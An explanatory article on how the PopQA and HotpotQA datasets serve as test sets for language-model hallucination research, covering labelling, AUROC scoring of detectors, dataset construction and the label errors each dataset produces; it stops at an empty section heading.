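# PopQA and HotpotQA as test sets for research on language-model hallucination

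## What a hallucination label is and how question-answering datasets supply it

PopQA (2022) and HotpotQA (2018) are public datasets of factual questions and their answers. Researchers use both to study hallucination in large language models, which occurs when a model states something false as if it were true. They generally put the questions to a model, compare each reply with the stored answer, and label the reply as correct or hallucinated. These labels show when models go wrong, and they serve as the answer key for testing software that tries to spot false answers.

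### One question from start to finish

One PopQA question is "What sport does Masahito Noto play?" In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) ran it three times on LLaDA 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, changing only the random seed. The model answered "baseball" every time. The dataset's answer is "football". None of the replies contains that word, so the researchers counted the question as hallucinated.

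They also computed a score that does not use the stored answer. It measures how often the three replies disagree, on the theory that a model that is guessing tends to give different answers each time. Here all three replies agree, so the score is 0, the lowest possible, and anyone relying on it would trust the answer "baseball". When the same model had to name the composer of "The Mission", it answered "various", "James Horner" and "The Doors". The stored answer is Ennio Morricone. All three replies differ, so the score is at its maximum and correctly indicates that the model's answers are unreliable.

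The literature calls the stored answer the *gold answer*, the mark "correct" or "hallucinated" the *label*, and the method that produces the suspicion score a *detector*. LLaDA was answering *closed-book*, which means it had no passage to read and no search engine, and relied only on what its parameters retained from training.

### Factual error and unfaithfulness

Some researchers use "hallucination" for a different fault, text that departs from a document the model has been given. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls this faithfulness hallucination and calls factual errors factuality hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a news article that says the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and a summary that says the regulator rejected it. A checker needs only the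 article to catch that mistake, but catching "baseball" takes knowledge of the world or a gold answer that stands in for it. From here on, "hallucination" means a factual error.

The two faults often occur separately. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, gave Qwen3.5-9B questions together with passages. On one dataset, 45.1% of the model's wrong answers appeared word for word in the passage.

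The opposite case is a true statement that the text does not support. This causes problems even in closed-book work, because a gold answer is itself a very short text. Suppose LLaDA had answered "football" and correctly added the name of a club. A labeller that requires the gold answer to support everything in the reply would call this a hallucination, since the word "football" does not establish the club. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) argue that automatic labellers often apply this stricter test when the researchers meant to measure factual correctness.

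In practice, labelling tends to leave out the other half of the definition, "as if it were true". Another PopQA question is about the religion of St George's Cathedral, and its gold answer is "Greek Orthodox". Llama 3.1 8B replied three times that there are several such cathedrals and that it could not determine the answer. Darshan and colleagues count this seemingly sensible reply as hallucinated because it does not contain the gold answer, and Liu and colleagues count "I don't know" as incorrect. In both studies, the label therefore means "not correct". This may make little numerical difference, since among questions that LLaDA and a similar model, Dream 7B, both got wrong, repeated refusal was the main behaviour in at most 2.2% of cases for either model.

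### Why short factual questions

A person or program has to judge whether each answer is true, and a useful study needs hundreds or thousands of these judgments. Judging long texts is slow. Valjakka and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 split model-written biographies into separate claims and the researchers marked each claim true or false by hand. Questions with one-word answers don't require this splitting and hand-marking, because the dataset already contains the correct answer and a program can compare the model's answer with it.

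Labeling answers automatically takes much less work than labeling them by hand. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), who introduced PopQA in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, ran all 14,282 of its questions through two versions of GPT-3 without retrieved text for $13. They accepted a reply as correct if any part of it exactly matched a gold answer, a test that takes almost no computation. Valjakka and colleagues used human labels, and their whole set contained 900 answers, 300 of which a second person checked independently. Liu and colleagues trained their detector on answers to 30,000 questions, which would have taken a great deal of work to label by hand.

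Short answers also leave less room for argument about what the model meant. *HACK* (2025), a study of how hallucination relates to a model's knowledge and certainty, uses closed-book questions for this reason. In its manual check of forty answers that had failed an exact comparison with the gold answer, only one was essentially right. The sample is small and limited to that study's questions and models, but the result explains why people were willing to trust exact comparison.

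A gold answer is often a list, since the same answer can be worded in several ways, and a reply that matches any entry counts as correct. The PopQA page posted by the user akariasai on the hosting site Hugging Face describes a field of "possible answers" for each question. In *popqa retrieval top20*, a copy of the dataset on the same site, the question about George Rankin's occupation has five: "politician", "political leader", "political figure", "polit." and "pol". The lists in that copy have between 1 and 190 entries.

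### The label belongs to the answer

A question has no hallucination label until a particular model has answered it under particular conditions, so a dataset doesn't come with a fixed set of hard questions that models hallucinate on. Darshan and colleagues gave the same 600 questions to LLaDA and Dream, and the two models received different labels on about one question in ten.

A model's accuracy can depend heavily on whether it has a passage to read. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, one model was asked what gemstone the Moonstone is in Wilkie Collins's novel. Closed-book, it answered "Moonstone", which only repeats the title. With a passage to read, it correctly answered "Diamond". Over 500 HotpotQA questions, Qwen3.5-9B was correct 37.8% of the time closed-book and 93.4% of the time when it could read the supporting paragraphs. Researchers who want many factual errors to study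 therefore usually withhold the passages. This also makes the errors easier to interpret, because a misleading passage cannot have caused them.

### Detectors and how AUROC scores them

A detector estimates how likely an answer is to be hallucinated without using the gold answer, since anyone who already had the gold answer would not need a detector. Some detectors, like the disagreement score above, compare several replies from the model. Others use the model's internal activity while it answers. Liu and colleagues built one of this second kind that outputs a probability that the answer is correct, such as 0.57 for "Moonstone" and 0.90 for "Diamond". Subtracting this probability from 1 gives a suspicion score.

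Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one.

Take six answers to six questions. Three are hallucinated, and a detector gives them scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Three are correct, with scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each hallucinated answer with each correct one makes nine pairs, and a pair earns 1 if the hallucinated answer has the higher score:

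| | Correct, 0.7 | Correct, 0.3 | Correct, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hallucinated, 0.9** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Hallucinated, 0.6** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Hallucinated, 0.2** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Six of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 6/9, or about 0.67. In general, with *m* hallucinated and *n* correct answers,

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (*m* × *n*).

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gets 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the detector had given 0.09, 0.06 and 0.02 to the hallucinated answers and 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01 to the correct ones, its AUROC would be the same, so a good AUROC does not mean that the scores can be read as probabilities.

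A disagreement detector gives the Masahito Noto question a score of 0, which can never be higher than the score of a correct answer. At best it ties with a correct answer that the model also repeated three times, and the rule for ties counts that as half a point. On the PopQA questions that Darshan and colleagues gave to LLaDA, the disagreement score had an AUROC of 0.66 overall. For about 65% of the hallucinated questions, most of the replies repeated the same wrong answer, and the AUROC for those was 0.52, hardly better than guessing. For the rest it was 0.92. The researchers point out that the contrast is partly circular, since agreement between replies defines the two groups and also produces the score.

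The two answers in a pair normally come from different questions, which *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) describes as standard practice. A detector can therefore do well by recognising the kind of question that models tend to get wrong, even if it cannot tell a true answer from a false answer to the same question.

### What a wrong label does

Every figure in the last few paragraphs depends on the labels. Some detectors, such as the one Liu and colleagues built, learn to match the labels on the training questions. Others, such as the one in *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026), need no training, and their designers use the labels only to score them. In both cases, the detector and the person evaluating it have no other access to the truth, so no later step will correct a wrong label.

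A *false positive label* marks a correct answer as hallucinated, as with the hypothetical reply that named Noto's club, while a *false negative label* marks a wrong answer as correct. For example, PopQA's matching rule would accept the wrong answer that George Rankin was a police officer, because "police" contains "pol", one of the question's five gold answers.

Suppose that the labelling rule was wrong about the "hallucinated" answer with a score of 0.2 in the table above, and the answer was in fact correct. The detector's low score was then right. Correcting the label gives two hallucinated and four correct answers, which make eight pairs, and the detector ranks seven of them in the right order. Its AUROC rises from 0.67 to 0.875, even though the detector has not changed.

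The effect of a single wrong label on AUROC depends mainly on the size of the smaller group, whether that is the correct or the incorrect answers, rather than on the total number of questions. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), an audit of detectors on small models, used 200 questions, of which the model Qwen2.5-3B answered only five (2.5%) correctly. Each of those five answers therefore appears in a fifth of the correct-incorrect pairs that AUROC compares. Across the audit's two models and four detectors, the 95% confidence intervals for AUROC were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide, and they account for sampling error but not for wrong labels.

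Labelling mistakes can also be systematic. A rule that consistently marks long correct replies as wrong will favour any detector that tends to flag long replies. Valjakka and colleagues conclude that when labels come from similarity to a gold answer, the results measure performance under that rule and should not count as general evidence that a detector finds factual errors. This seems right, and it applies to much of the published work.

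### Why these two datasets

Answering a PopQA question requires a single fact, such as a person's sport or a film's composer. The dataset also includes monthly Wikipedia page views for each question's subject, so researchers can order the questions from obscure to famous. HotpotQA questions require combining two facts. For example, to name the language of the people whose principal town was Anhaica, a model has to identify both the people and their language. With both datasets, researchers can check whether a finding about missing facts also holds when the model has to connect two facts.

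The other common choices are TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, which *DRIFT* (2026) describes as real Google searches paired with answers from Wikipedia. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026) includes both among its four "standard QA datasets" and uses neither PopQA nor HotpotQA. *Lowest Span Confidence* treats PopQA as a similar task to TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The form is similar, but the subjects differ, because Mallen and colleagues built PopQA after finding that famous people and places dominate sets like Natural Questions. This difference can affect a model's accuracy considerably. In closed-book tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered 70.8% of the TriviaQA questions, 42.7% of those from Natural Questions, and 22.4% of those from PopQA.

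## PopQA: how it was built, what it measures and where its answers fail

Mallen and colleagues built PopQA to test whether a language model is more likely to know a fact when people often talk about the fact's subject. Natural Questions is biased towards famous subjects, and its wording varies so much that its questions are hard to sort by the kind of fact they ask for. The researchers therefore used a program to generate questions from a database, which made it easy to cover obscure subjects and attach a popularity figure to every question. This method also explains many of the faults in the gold answers, since *When Not to Trust Language Models* does not describe anyone checking the individual questions.

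### Turning database entries into questions

The facts come from Wikidata, a database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. Wikidata records a fact as a *triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (Louisiana, capital, Baton Rouge). To make a question, the program puts the subject's name into a sentence template that the researchers wrote for that relation. The object becomes a gold answer.

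PopQA covers 16 relations, with one template for each. In *Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2023), Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues counted the questions for each relation. Their total is 14,267, which is 15 fewer than Mallen and colleagues gave to GPT-3.

| Relation | Template | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| director | Who was the director of X? | 1,999 |
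| screenwriter | Who was the screenwriter for X? | 1,999 |
| genre | What genre is X? | 1,619 |
| producer | Who was the producer of X? | 1,520 |
| author | Who is the author of X? | 1,514 |
| composer | Who was the composer of X? | 978 |
| country | In what country is X? | 838 |
| capital | What is the capital of X? | 645 |
| place of birth | In what city was X born? | 584 |
| father | Who is the father of X? | 570 |
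| sport | What sport does X play? | 547 |
| occupation | What is X's occupation? | 532 |
| capital of | What is X the capital of? | 363 |
| religion | What is the religion of X? | 338 |
| mother | Who is the mother of X? | 187 |
| color | What color is X? | 34 |

The top six rows, which are mostly about films, books and music, contain 9,629 questions, or 67% of the dataset. An overall PopQA score therefore depends heavily on how well a model knows who created which works. The dataset has so few colour questions that one answer changes a model's accuracy on them by three percentage points.

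Wikidata often links a subject to several objects by the same relation, and PopQA accepts any of them as an answer. For example, the Marx Brothers film *The Cocoanuts* credits two directors, and if Wikidata lists both, naming either one counts as correct. *Dataset Card for PopQA*, by akariasai, also describes fields for aliases, the alternative names that Wikidata holds for an object. So a true answer counts as correct only if a volunteer entered the fact in Wikidata and the model uses a listed name.

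PopQA uses a single template for each relation. Mallen and colleagues tried several templates and found that their overall results changed little. Rabinovich and colleagues looked at individual answers and found that rewording a question often changed them. They wrote three to ten paraphrases for each relation, such as "What job does X do?" for occupation, which expanded PopQA to 118,643 questions. They put these to five models with random sampling turned off, so that only the wording could change an answer, and scored how similar in meaning a model's answers were across different wordings of the same question. Identical answers score 1, and "politician" and "german politician" score 0.70. The averages for the different relations and models ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9.

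Both findings can be true. If a new template corrects about as many of a model's answers as it makes wrong, accuracy stays about the same even though many individual answers change. This matters more for hallucination research than for measuring accuracy, because researchers label each answer separately. Some of the answers they label as hallucinated would probably have been correct with a different template.

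### Which facts the program kept

If the program had picked triples from Wikidata at random, nearly all the questions would have been about subjects that few people have heard of. Mallen and colleagues needed famous subjects too, so they made the chance of keeping a triple depend on how often the subject's names appear in a random sample of C4, a public collection of web text. The sample was 800 MB, which is something like 130 million words. For each triple, the program drew a random number *R* between 0 and 1, and it kept the triple only if

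*f* > exp(8*R* − 6),

where *f* is the frequency of the subject's names in the sample. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*R* < (6 + ln *f*) / 8.

Since *R* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is the probability of keeping the triple. (Where it comes out below 0 or above 1, the probability is 0 or 1.)

The paper calls *f* a "term frequency" and gives no unit. If it is a plain count, the probabilities are:

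| Times the subject's names appear | Chance of keeping the triple |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 8 or more | 100% |

On this reading, the rule mainly removes subjects that never appear in the sample. It does little to favour famous subjects over moderately obscure ones, because a president whose name appears ten thousand times is only a third more likely to be kept than a village whose name appears once. If *f* is a rate that can fall below 1, the rule favours famous subjects much more, because the chance of being kept is 17% at a rate of 0.01, 46% at 0.1 and 75% at 1.

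Under both readings, a subject whose names never appear in the sample cannot enter the dataset. PopQA's rarest subjects are therefore less obscure than much of Wikidata, and a model's accuracy on them is probably higher than it would be on random Wikidata facts.

The rule probably also favoured subjects that share their names with other people or things, a side effect the paper does not discuss. The program counted matching text whether or not it referred to the right thing. An obscure film called *Black* gets matches from the surname Black and other uses of the word, while an equally obscure film with a long, distinctive title gets almost none. Subjects with shared names are also the most likely to produce ambiguous questions.

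To keep the dataset varied, the program stopped taking triples for a relation once it had 2,000. Only director and screenwriter came close to this limit.

### What page views measure

Although the program used web text to select triples, PopQA measures popularity by monthly page views, which range from 2 to more than 15 million according to Rabinovich and colleagues. Mallen and colleagues would ideally have counted how often each subject appears in a model's training text, but matching names to entities across billions of words takes a great deal of computation. The count was impossible for GPT-3 because OpenAI had not released the training text. Page views are free to look up, though the researchers acknowledge that they change over time and may not reflect how much people write about a subject.

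Other researchers measure popularity differently. EntityQuestions, an earlier dataset also drawn from Wikidata, uses the number of links to a subject's Wikipedia page. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which describes a tool for generating datasets with a chosen mix of famous and obscure subjects, adds the number of edits, the length of the page and the number of Wikidata triples containing the entity.

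PopQA also records page views for the object, and researchers disagree about whether to use them. Mallen and colleagues left them out because they wanted to predict a model's success from the question alone. Rabinovich and colleagues also left them out, because the correct answer is not yet known when predicting whether a model's answer is right. *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) instead sorts PopQA questions by the average of the subject's and object's page views.

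The choice can reverse which of two questions ranks as more popular. Suppose that a little-known politician's page gets 100 views a month and the page for "politician" gets 100,000, for an average of 50,050. A question about a film with 40,000 views and a director with 1,000 has an average of 20,500. Sorting by the average ranks the politician question as more popular, though the politician is much less well known than the film. Two papers that report results on "popular PopQA questions" may therefore be describing different sets of questions.

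Using a single number for each subject has a more basic problem, because people may discuss one fact about a subject constantly and another almost never. The designers of WiTQA, a later dataset, made this objection. *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge* (2024) explains that WiTQA measures popularity by counting how often a subject and a relation occur together. The WiTQA study, *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024), found that large models have trouble with rare pairs of subject and relation but can remember commonly discussed facts about less common subjects. A model might know which country a small town is in but not who composed the music for a fairly well-known film, even though PopQA's page views would make the film look easier.

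### How accuracy depends on popularity

Mallen and colleagues tested ten models in 2022: four from the OPT family (1.3 to 13 billion parameters), four from the GPT-Neo family (1.3 to 20 billion) and two versions of GPT-3. The prompt for the OPT and GPT-Neo models included 15 example questions with answers, one from each relation other than the one being tested. The researchers gave GPT-3 no examples because the longer prompts would have cost more than $3,000 across all their experiments. GPT-3 still did best, answering 35% of questions correctly, compared with 25% for the largest GPT-Neo model.

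The PopQA paper measured the effect of popularity by scoring each answer 1 if correct and 0 if not, then correlating the scores with the logarithm of the subject's page views, separately for each relation. The correlation was positive for almost all relations. It was highest for the later version of GPT-3, at roughly 0.4, and only about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model, presumably because that model had learned too little about even famous subjects for popularity to make much difference.

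A correlation of 0.4 is clear evidence of a link, but popularity is not a good predictor for any one question. Page views account for about a sixth of the variation in whether answers were correct (0.4² = 0.16). Some of the remaining variation probably arises because page views are the same for every fact about a subject, a problem that WiTQA addresses.

The paper's most widely applicable claim is that larger models can remember somewhat less popular facts, but no practical increase in size would get them far into the *long tail*, the very large number of subjects that few people look up. Larger models did much better overall, but most of the improvement came from popular subjects. Accuracy rose with size on subjects with more than 10,000 views a month and stayed fairly flat on less popular ones. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, 28% of the dataset, accuracy was 15%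 for the GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters, 16% for the one with 20 billion and 19% for GPT-3.

Some of these findings have held up with later models and data. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* confirms that larger models are good at recalling popular facts and weaker on rare ones. Small models still do badly on PopQA. In the 2026 tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B's closed-book score was well below GPT-3's from 2022. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that several years of better training have let a small model memorise obscure facts.

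The conclusion about size is less certain. GPT-3 was the strongest model in the experiment, and models released over the next four years differ from it in training data and methods as well as size. The 19% figure describes a 2022 model and does not show how well the best models of 2026 recall facts about rare subjects.

### Questions that a model can guess

Mallen and colleagues found that the link between popularity and accuracy disappears for questions about countries, where the models answered many questions correctly but did no better on famous places than on obscure ones. This is probably because a place's name often indicates its country. For example, a model can recognise that a village's name is Polish even if it has never encountered that village.

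Colour questions have few possible answers, which makes them guessable for a different reason. The models often just gave a common colour, such as red. Some questions in EntityQuestions contain their own answers. One of its capital questions is about the canton of Marseille-Belsunce, and the gold answer is "Marseille". Many of the least popular subjects in that relation have names that include the answer, so accuracy is high for very obscure places, falls for moderately popular ones and rises again for famous ones.

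Rabinovich and colleagues found a similar pattern in the five models they tested, none of which belonged to the OPT or GPT-3 families. Colour and sport were among the easiest relations for every model, and author and director were among the hardest. They suggest this is partly because there are few colours to choose from but an almost unlimited number of personal names.

A lucky guess gets the label "correct", just like a remembered fact. For the question "What sport does Masahito Noto play?", baseball and football are both sensible guesses because the name is Japanese. LLaDA wrongly answered "baseball", but a model with equally little information about Noto could have answered "football" and been marked correct.

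Questions about country, sport and colour make up only 10% of PopQA, but they can make up a much larger share of a model's correct answers, because models do well on them and badly on most others. If a model got 70% of these questions right and 25% of the whole dataset right, they would supply about 28% of its correct answers. A researcher who uses correct answers as examples of what a model knows would therefore include many guesses.

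### Names that several people or things share

PopQA's questions identify their subjects only by name, which causes some of its clearest labelling errors. For example, the gold answer to "What is Michael Shelley's occupation?" is "singer-songwriter". GPT-3 answered correctly from memory. When Mallen and colleagues gave it a Wikipedia passage about a mathematician of the same name, it replied that Michael Shelley is an American applied mathematician. This was true of the man in the passage, but the matching rule marked it wrong.

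"Who was the director of Black?" has the same weakness. The gold answer is Sanjay Leela Bhansali, who directed an Indian film of that name. GPT-3 named him when it answered from memory, but with a passage about the American director Noel Black it answered "Noel Black". This is a mistake, because the model gave a director named Black rather than the director of a film called *Black*. But a model could also be marked wrong for a sensible answer. Adil El Arbi and Bilall Fallah directed a 2015 Belgian film called *Black*, and the question doesn't specify which film is meant.

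The most sensible response to some questions is to ask what they mean. "What genre is Unknown?" refers to an American fantasy magazine published from 1939 to 1943. GPT-3 answered that "Unknown" is not a specific genre of music and began to list things it could refer to. The researchers counted this as a failure, as Darshan and colleagues did with Llama's reply about the many cathedrals named after St George.

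Shared names can also make an answer about the wrong subject look correct. The question "In what country is Pierre?" is about the city in South Dakota. GPT-3 answered from memory that Pierre is in France. Given a passage about the American basketball player Jonas Pierre, it answered that Pierre is from the United States, and the rule marked this as correct. Mallen and colleagues point out that this answer was correct only by coincidence, because it described the wrong Pierre.

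These examples come from an experiment on whether giving a model a retrieved passage helps. For GPT-3, a passage turned a wrong answer into a correct one on 17% of questions and a correct answer into a wrong one on 10%. Among the latter questions, only 14% of the passages contained a gold answer, compared with 42% over the whole dataset. The researchers' examples suggest that the search most often failed by finding a page about an irrelevant subject or another person with the same name. This supports their conclusion that bad passages mislead models, but it also means some of the apparent harm comes from labelling. The Shelley reply accurately describes the man in the passage, and a person given the same question and page would probably say "mathematician" too.

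PopQA gives the Wikidata number and Wikipedia page title of each question's subject, which is enough to tell these subjects apart. When several pages would otherwise have the same title, Wikipedia usually adds a description in brackets, as in "Unknown (magazine)". Researchers could put this fuller title into the question, or set aside every question whose subject has a bracketed title and check whether their results change. The check would be far quicker than reading 14,000 questions, but it would miss some cases, because Wikipedia often leaves the best-known bearer of a name without brackets and has no page for many others.

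### Missing, doubtful and outdated answers

A PopQA question can have a clear subject but an incomplete list of accepted answers. The gold answer for the producer of the 1998 horror film *The Faculty* is Robert Rodriguez. GPT-3's answer from memory named Elizabeth Avellan and Robert Rodriguez, and the rule marked it correct because it contains Rodriguez's name. When given a passage, GPT-3 named only Avellan, and the rule marked that answer wrong. Avellan did produce the film, but her name was missing from the accepted answers, so the second answer's label is a false positive.

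Grading here depended on whether the model happened to mention a second producer. The same problem can arise with any relation that allows several true answers, such as a film's screenwriters or a person's occupations. If Wikidata lists only some of them, a model that gives one of the others will appear to hallucinate. Producer and screenwriter, two of the relations most open to this problem, account for a quarter of PopQA's questions.

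Other gold answers are open to dispute. PopQA lists Walter Wanger as the producer of *The Cocoanuts*, but according to the Wikipedia passage that the researchers retrieved, he was uncredited. Learning the film's on-screen credits would not lead a model to name him. GPT-3 answered Florenz Ziegfeld from memory, so this case did not produce a false positive label.

PopQA's religion questions are often badly formed. The template works for a person, but Rabinovich and colleagues found that the subjects also include Swedes, Arabs, Boston College, the Bourbon Restoration and the Assumption of Mary. "What is the religion of Assumption of Mary?" is ungrammatical, and it is unclear what kind of answer would be correct. All five models they tested answered the religion questions fairly consistently across paraphrases but with low accuracy, whereas in the other relations with few possible answers, high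 consistency came with high accuracy. The models may have shared some wrong guesses about religion, but some poor gold answers could also explain the pattern, so these 338 questions are a good place to begin a manual check.

Facts also change after a dataset is published. In April 2025, the file listing for akariasai's *PopQA* showed that the file of questions and answers had not changed for more than two years. The effect should be limited, because most PopQA questions are about things that do not change, such as who directed a film or where someone was born. Answers about capitals are more likely to go out of date, as are those about occupations, since people take up new careers. The popularity figures probably go out of date faster than the answers, because a news story or a new film can multiply a page's views within days.

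Mallen and colleagues do not report what share of the gold answers are wrong, incomplete or ambiguous. Of the four published examples in which a passage apparently made GPT-3 worse, one reply was correct and another was true of a namesake. These examples cannot provide an estimate of how many labels are bad, because there are only four and Mallen and colleagues chose them to illustrate when passages help or hurt.

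The errors may be more common for obscure subjects. Volunteers have probably spent less time completing the Wikidata entry of a film that few people have seen. An obscure subject is also more likely to share its name with something better known, and the model will then answer about the better-known one. In both cases, true answers would be marked wrong more often as popularity falls. Some of the measured link between popularity and accuracy could therefore come from the labels and not from what models have memorized. Bad labels are unlikely to explain the whole link, since they would affect small models as well, and the correlation was much weaker for those. But *When Not to Trust Language Models* does not separate the two causes.

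### Subsets of rare subjects

Many studies use only PopQA's questions about rare subjects, where a model's memory is weakest. One common subset contains the 1,399 questions whose subjects have fewer than 100 page views a month, about a tenth of the dataset. *Compressing Long Context for Enhancing RAG with AMR-based Concept Distillation* (2024) sets the limit at 500 views instead. Its experiments test how models read retrieved documents, so it also requires every document that accompanies a question to contain the answer. This leaves between 66 and 1,307 items, depending on the number of documents. Both selections differ from the 4,000 least popular questions that Mallen and colleagues used, so two scores on "long-tail PopQA" may not be comparable.

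If labelling errors are more common for obscure subjects, these subsets have a higher error rate than the full dataset. Their labels are also hard to check by hand. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* reports that many rare entities have Wikipedia pages of only one or two sentences, which may not mention the fact in question. Its dataset generator can therefore exclude pages that are too short or that Wikipedia's editors have marked as incomplete.

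*RPDR* (2026) handles the problem with an automatic check. It follows PopQA's method to produce about 86,000 new questions about rare subjects, which it uses to train a search system. For each question, a keyword search finds 1,000 passages, and the question stays only if the gold answer appears in them. This removes some facts that are in Wikidata but that no accessible text supports. It does not detect a second correct answer that is missing from Wikidata, so it would have kept the question about *The Faculty*. It also does little about shared names, because the 1,000 passages could include both the singer Michael Shelley and the mathematician.

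## HotpotQA: how it was built, what it measures and where its answers fail

People wrote each HotpotQA question about a pair of Wikipedia paragraphs. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) wanted to test whether software could answer a question by combining facts from two documents, and they assumed it would have the documents to read. Hallucination researchers usually withhold the documents. This change causes many of the problems with the labels, because a question and answer written for a reader who can see the right paragraph may not work for a model that relies on memory.

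### From Wikipedia links to questions

Yang and colleagues began with a copy of English Wikipedia from 1 October 2017. They took the first paragraph of each article and recorded every link from it to another article. Linked articles are usually related, which makes it easier to think of a question that involves both.

The linked article supplies the *bridge entity*, the person or thing that connects the two facts. In "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", it is Thom Yorke. A reader has to identify him and then find his date of birth. Articles about countries make poor bridges because many pages link to them without having much in common with them. So do articles on technical subjects like the IPv4 internet protocol, because crowd workers struggle to ask good questions about them. The researchers therefore used only bridge entities from 591 categories, which they selected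 by hand from lists of popular pages, so the questions lean towards well-known subjects.

Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a pair of paragraphs and wrote a question that was supposed to need both. They also gave the answer and marked the sentences needed to reach it, which the dataset calls *supporting facts*. One pair describes the band Mother Love Bone and *Return to Olympus*, the only album by the band Malfunkshun. The worker asked for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the band's album *Apple* came out. One paragraph identifies him as Andrew Wood, and the other names his earlier band, Malfunkshun, which is the gold answer.

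About a quarter of the time, the workers instead saw two articles from one of 42 lists of similar things, such as the world's highest mountains, and wrote a *comparison question*. Some of these had to be yes/no questions, because one article can be enough to answer other comparison questions. For example, a reader can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" from the Iron Maiden article alone, but needs both articles to tell whether the two bands come from the same country.

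Some of the workers who wrote HotpotQA's questions earned bonuses for writing the most questions, and others for the number they wrote per hour. Neither bonus depended on the quality of the questions.

Yang and colleagues later sorted 100 questions from the development and test sets by the reasoning they require:

| What a reader has to do | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a bridge entity, then find a fact about it | 42% | Which team does the 2015 Diamond Head Classic's most valuable player play for? |
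| Compare two things | 27% | Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members? |
| Find something that meets two conditions | 15% | Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed "The Cobra"? |
| Infer where or what something is from a bridge entity | 6% | What city is Marine Air Control Group 28 in? |
| Combine more than two facts | 2% | Which other towns joined Yodobashi in the ward that gave a camera chain its name? |
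| Read only one of the paragraphs | 6% | |
| Nothing, because the paragraphs do not contain the answer | 2% | |

### How the researchers divided the questions

Yang and colleagues divided the dataset's 112,779 questions by difficulty. They first read between three and ten questions from each of the most productive workers, who had written more than 70% of the questions. If nearly all of a worker's sampled questions needed only one paragraph to answer, they put all of that worker's questions into an easy training set. This removed many one-paragraph questions from the rest of the dataset, but not those written by generally careful workers or by people who had contributed only a few questions.

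The researchers then trained a question-answering model on part of the remaining data, had it answer the rest, and rotated the parts until it had attempted every question. The 60% it answered correctly and with high confidence became the medium training set. They randomly divided the remaining hard questions into four sets.

| Set | Questions |
|---|---|
| Training, easy | 18,089 |
| Training, medium | 56,814 |
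| Training, hard | 15,661 |
| Development | 7,405 |
| Test, for the distractor setting | 7,405 |
| Test, for the full-wiki setting | 7,405 |

Most published work uses the development set, because the test answers are not public. Verma, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *KGCaRe* for evaluating their question-answering system on 500 development questions. Liu and colleagues also used a sample of this size. With 500 questions, chance alone can move an accuracy figure by about four percentage points in either direction.

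The development set's questions are hard in that a 2018 model failed to answer them confidently while reading the relevant paragraphs. This is a poor measure of how obscure the facts are, so a closed-book model may answer some development questions more easily than the "easy" training questions.

The filter also changed the mix of questions. Questions with two conditions, like the one about The Cobra, make up 32% of a sample from the medium training set but only 15% of the development sample. A detector trained on the training questions and tested on the development questions is therefore tested on a different mix from the one it was trained on.

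The filter probably also concentrated faulty questions in the development set. A model is unlikely to give a wrong gold answer with high confidence, so the filter would usually have put a question with a wrong gold answer among the hard ones. The hard questions are 40% of those that went through the filter. If every faulty question were among them, their fault rate would be two and a half times that of the unfiltered set. Yang and colleagues found 2% of questions unanswerable both in their development and test sample and in a sample of medium and hard training questions, but each sample had only 100 questions, too few to show a difference of this size.

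### Taking the paragraphs away

The original benchmark has two settings. In the *distractor* setting, a model receives the two paragraphs that the worker saw, mixed with eight others that share words with the question. In the *full-wiki* setting, it must find the right paragraphs among the opening paragraphs of more than five million articles. The 2018 model's answers exactly matched the gold answer on 45% of test questions in the distractor setting and 25% in the full-wiki setting. The researchers attribute most of the drop to how hard it is to find both paragraphs.

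Closed-book testing removes the paragraphs, which produces more errors to study. But the model can no longer copy the gold answer from the page. To be marked correct, it has to remember the fact and also happen to phrase it in the words that the worker copied from Wikipedia in 2017.

Guessing also becomes a bigger problem. Jiang and Bansal (2019) report in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* that comparison questions make up 21% of the development set. Most of them have only two possible answers, either "yes" and "no" or the two things the question names. A model that knew nothing about the subjects would get about half of these right by guessing, which would add around ten percentage points to its accuracy. The model that Liu and colleagues tested was right about 38% of the time closed-book, so guesses could account for more than a quarter of its correct answers.

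Partial knowledge is also often enough to answer correctly. A model can say whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first without having either date of birth, just from the information that Conan Doyle was a Victorian and Lively is a modern novelist.

### Three causes of a wrong answer

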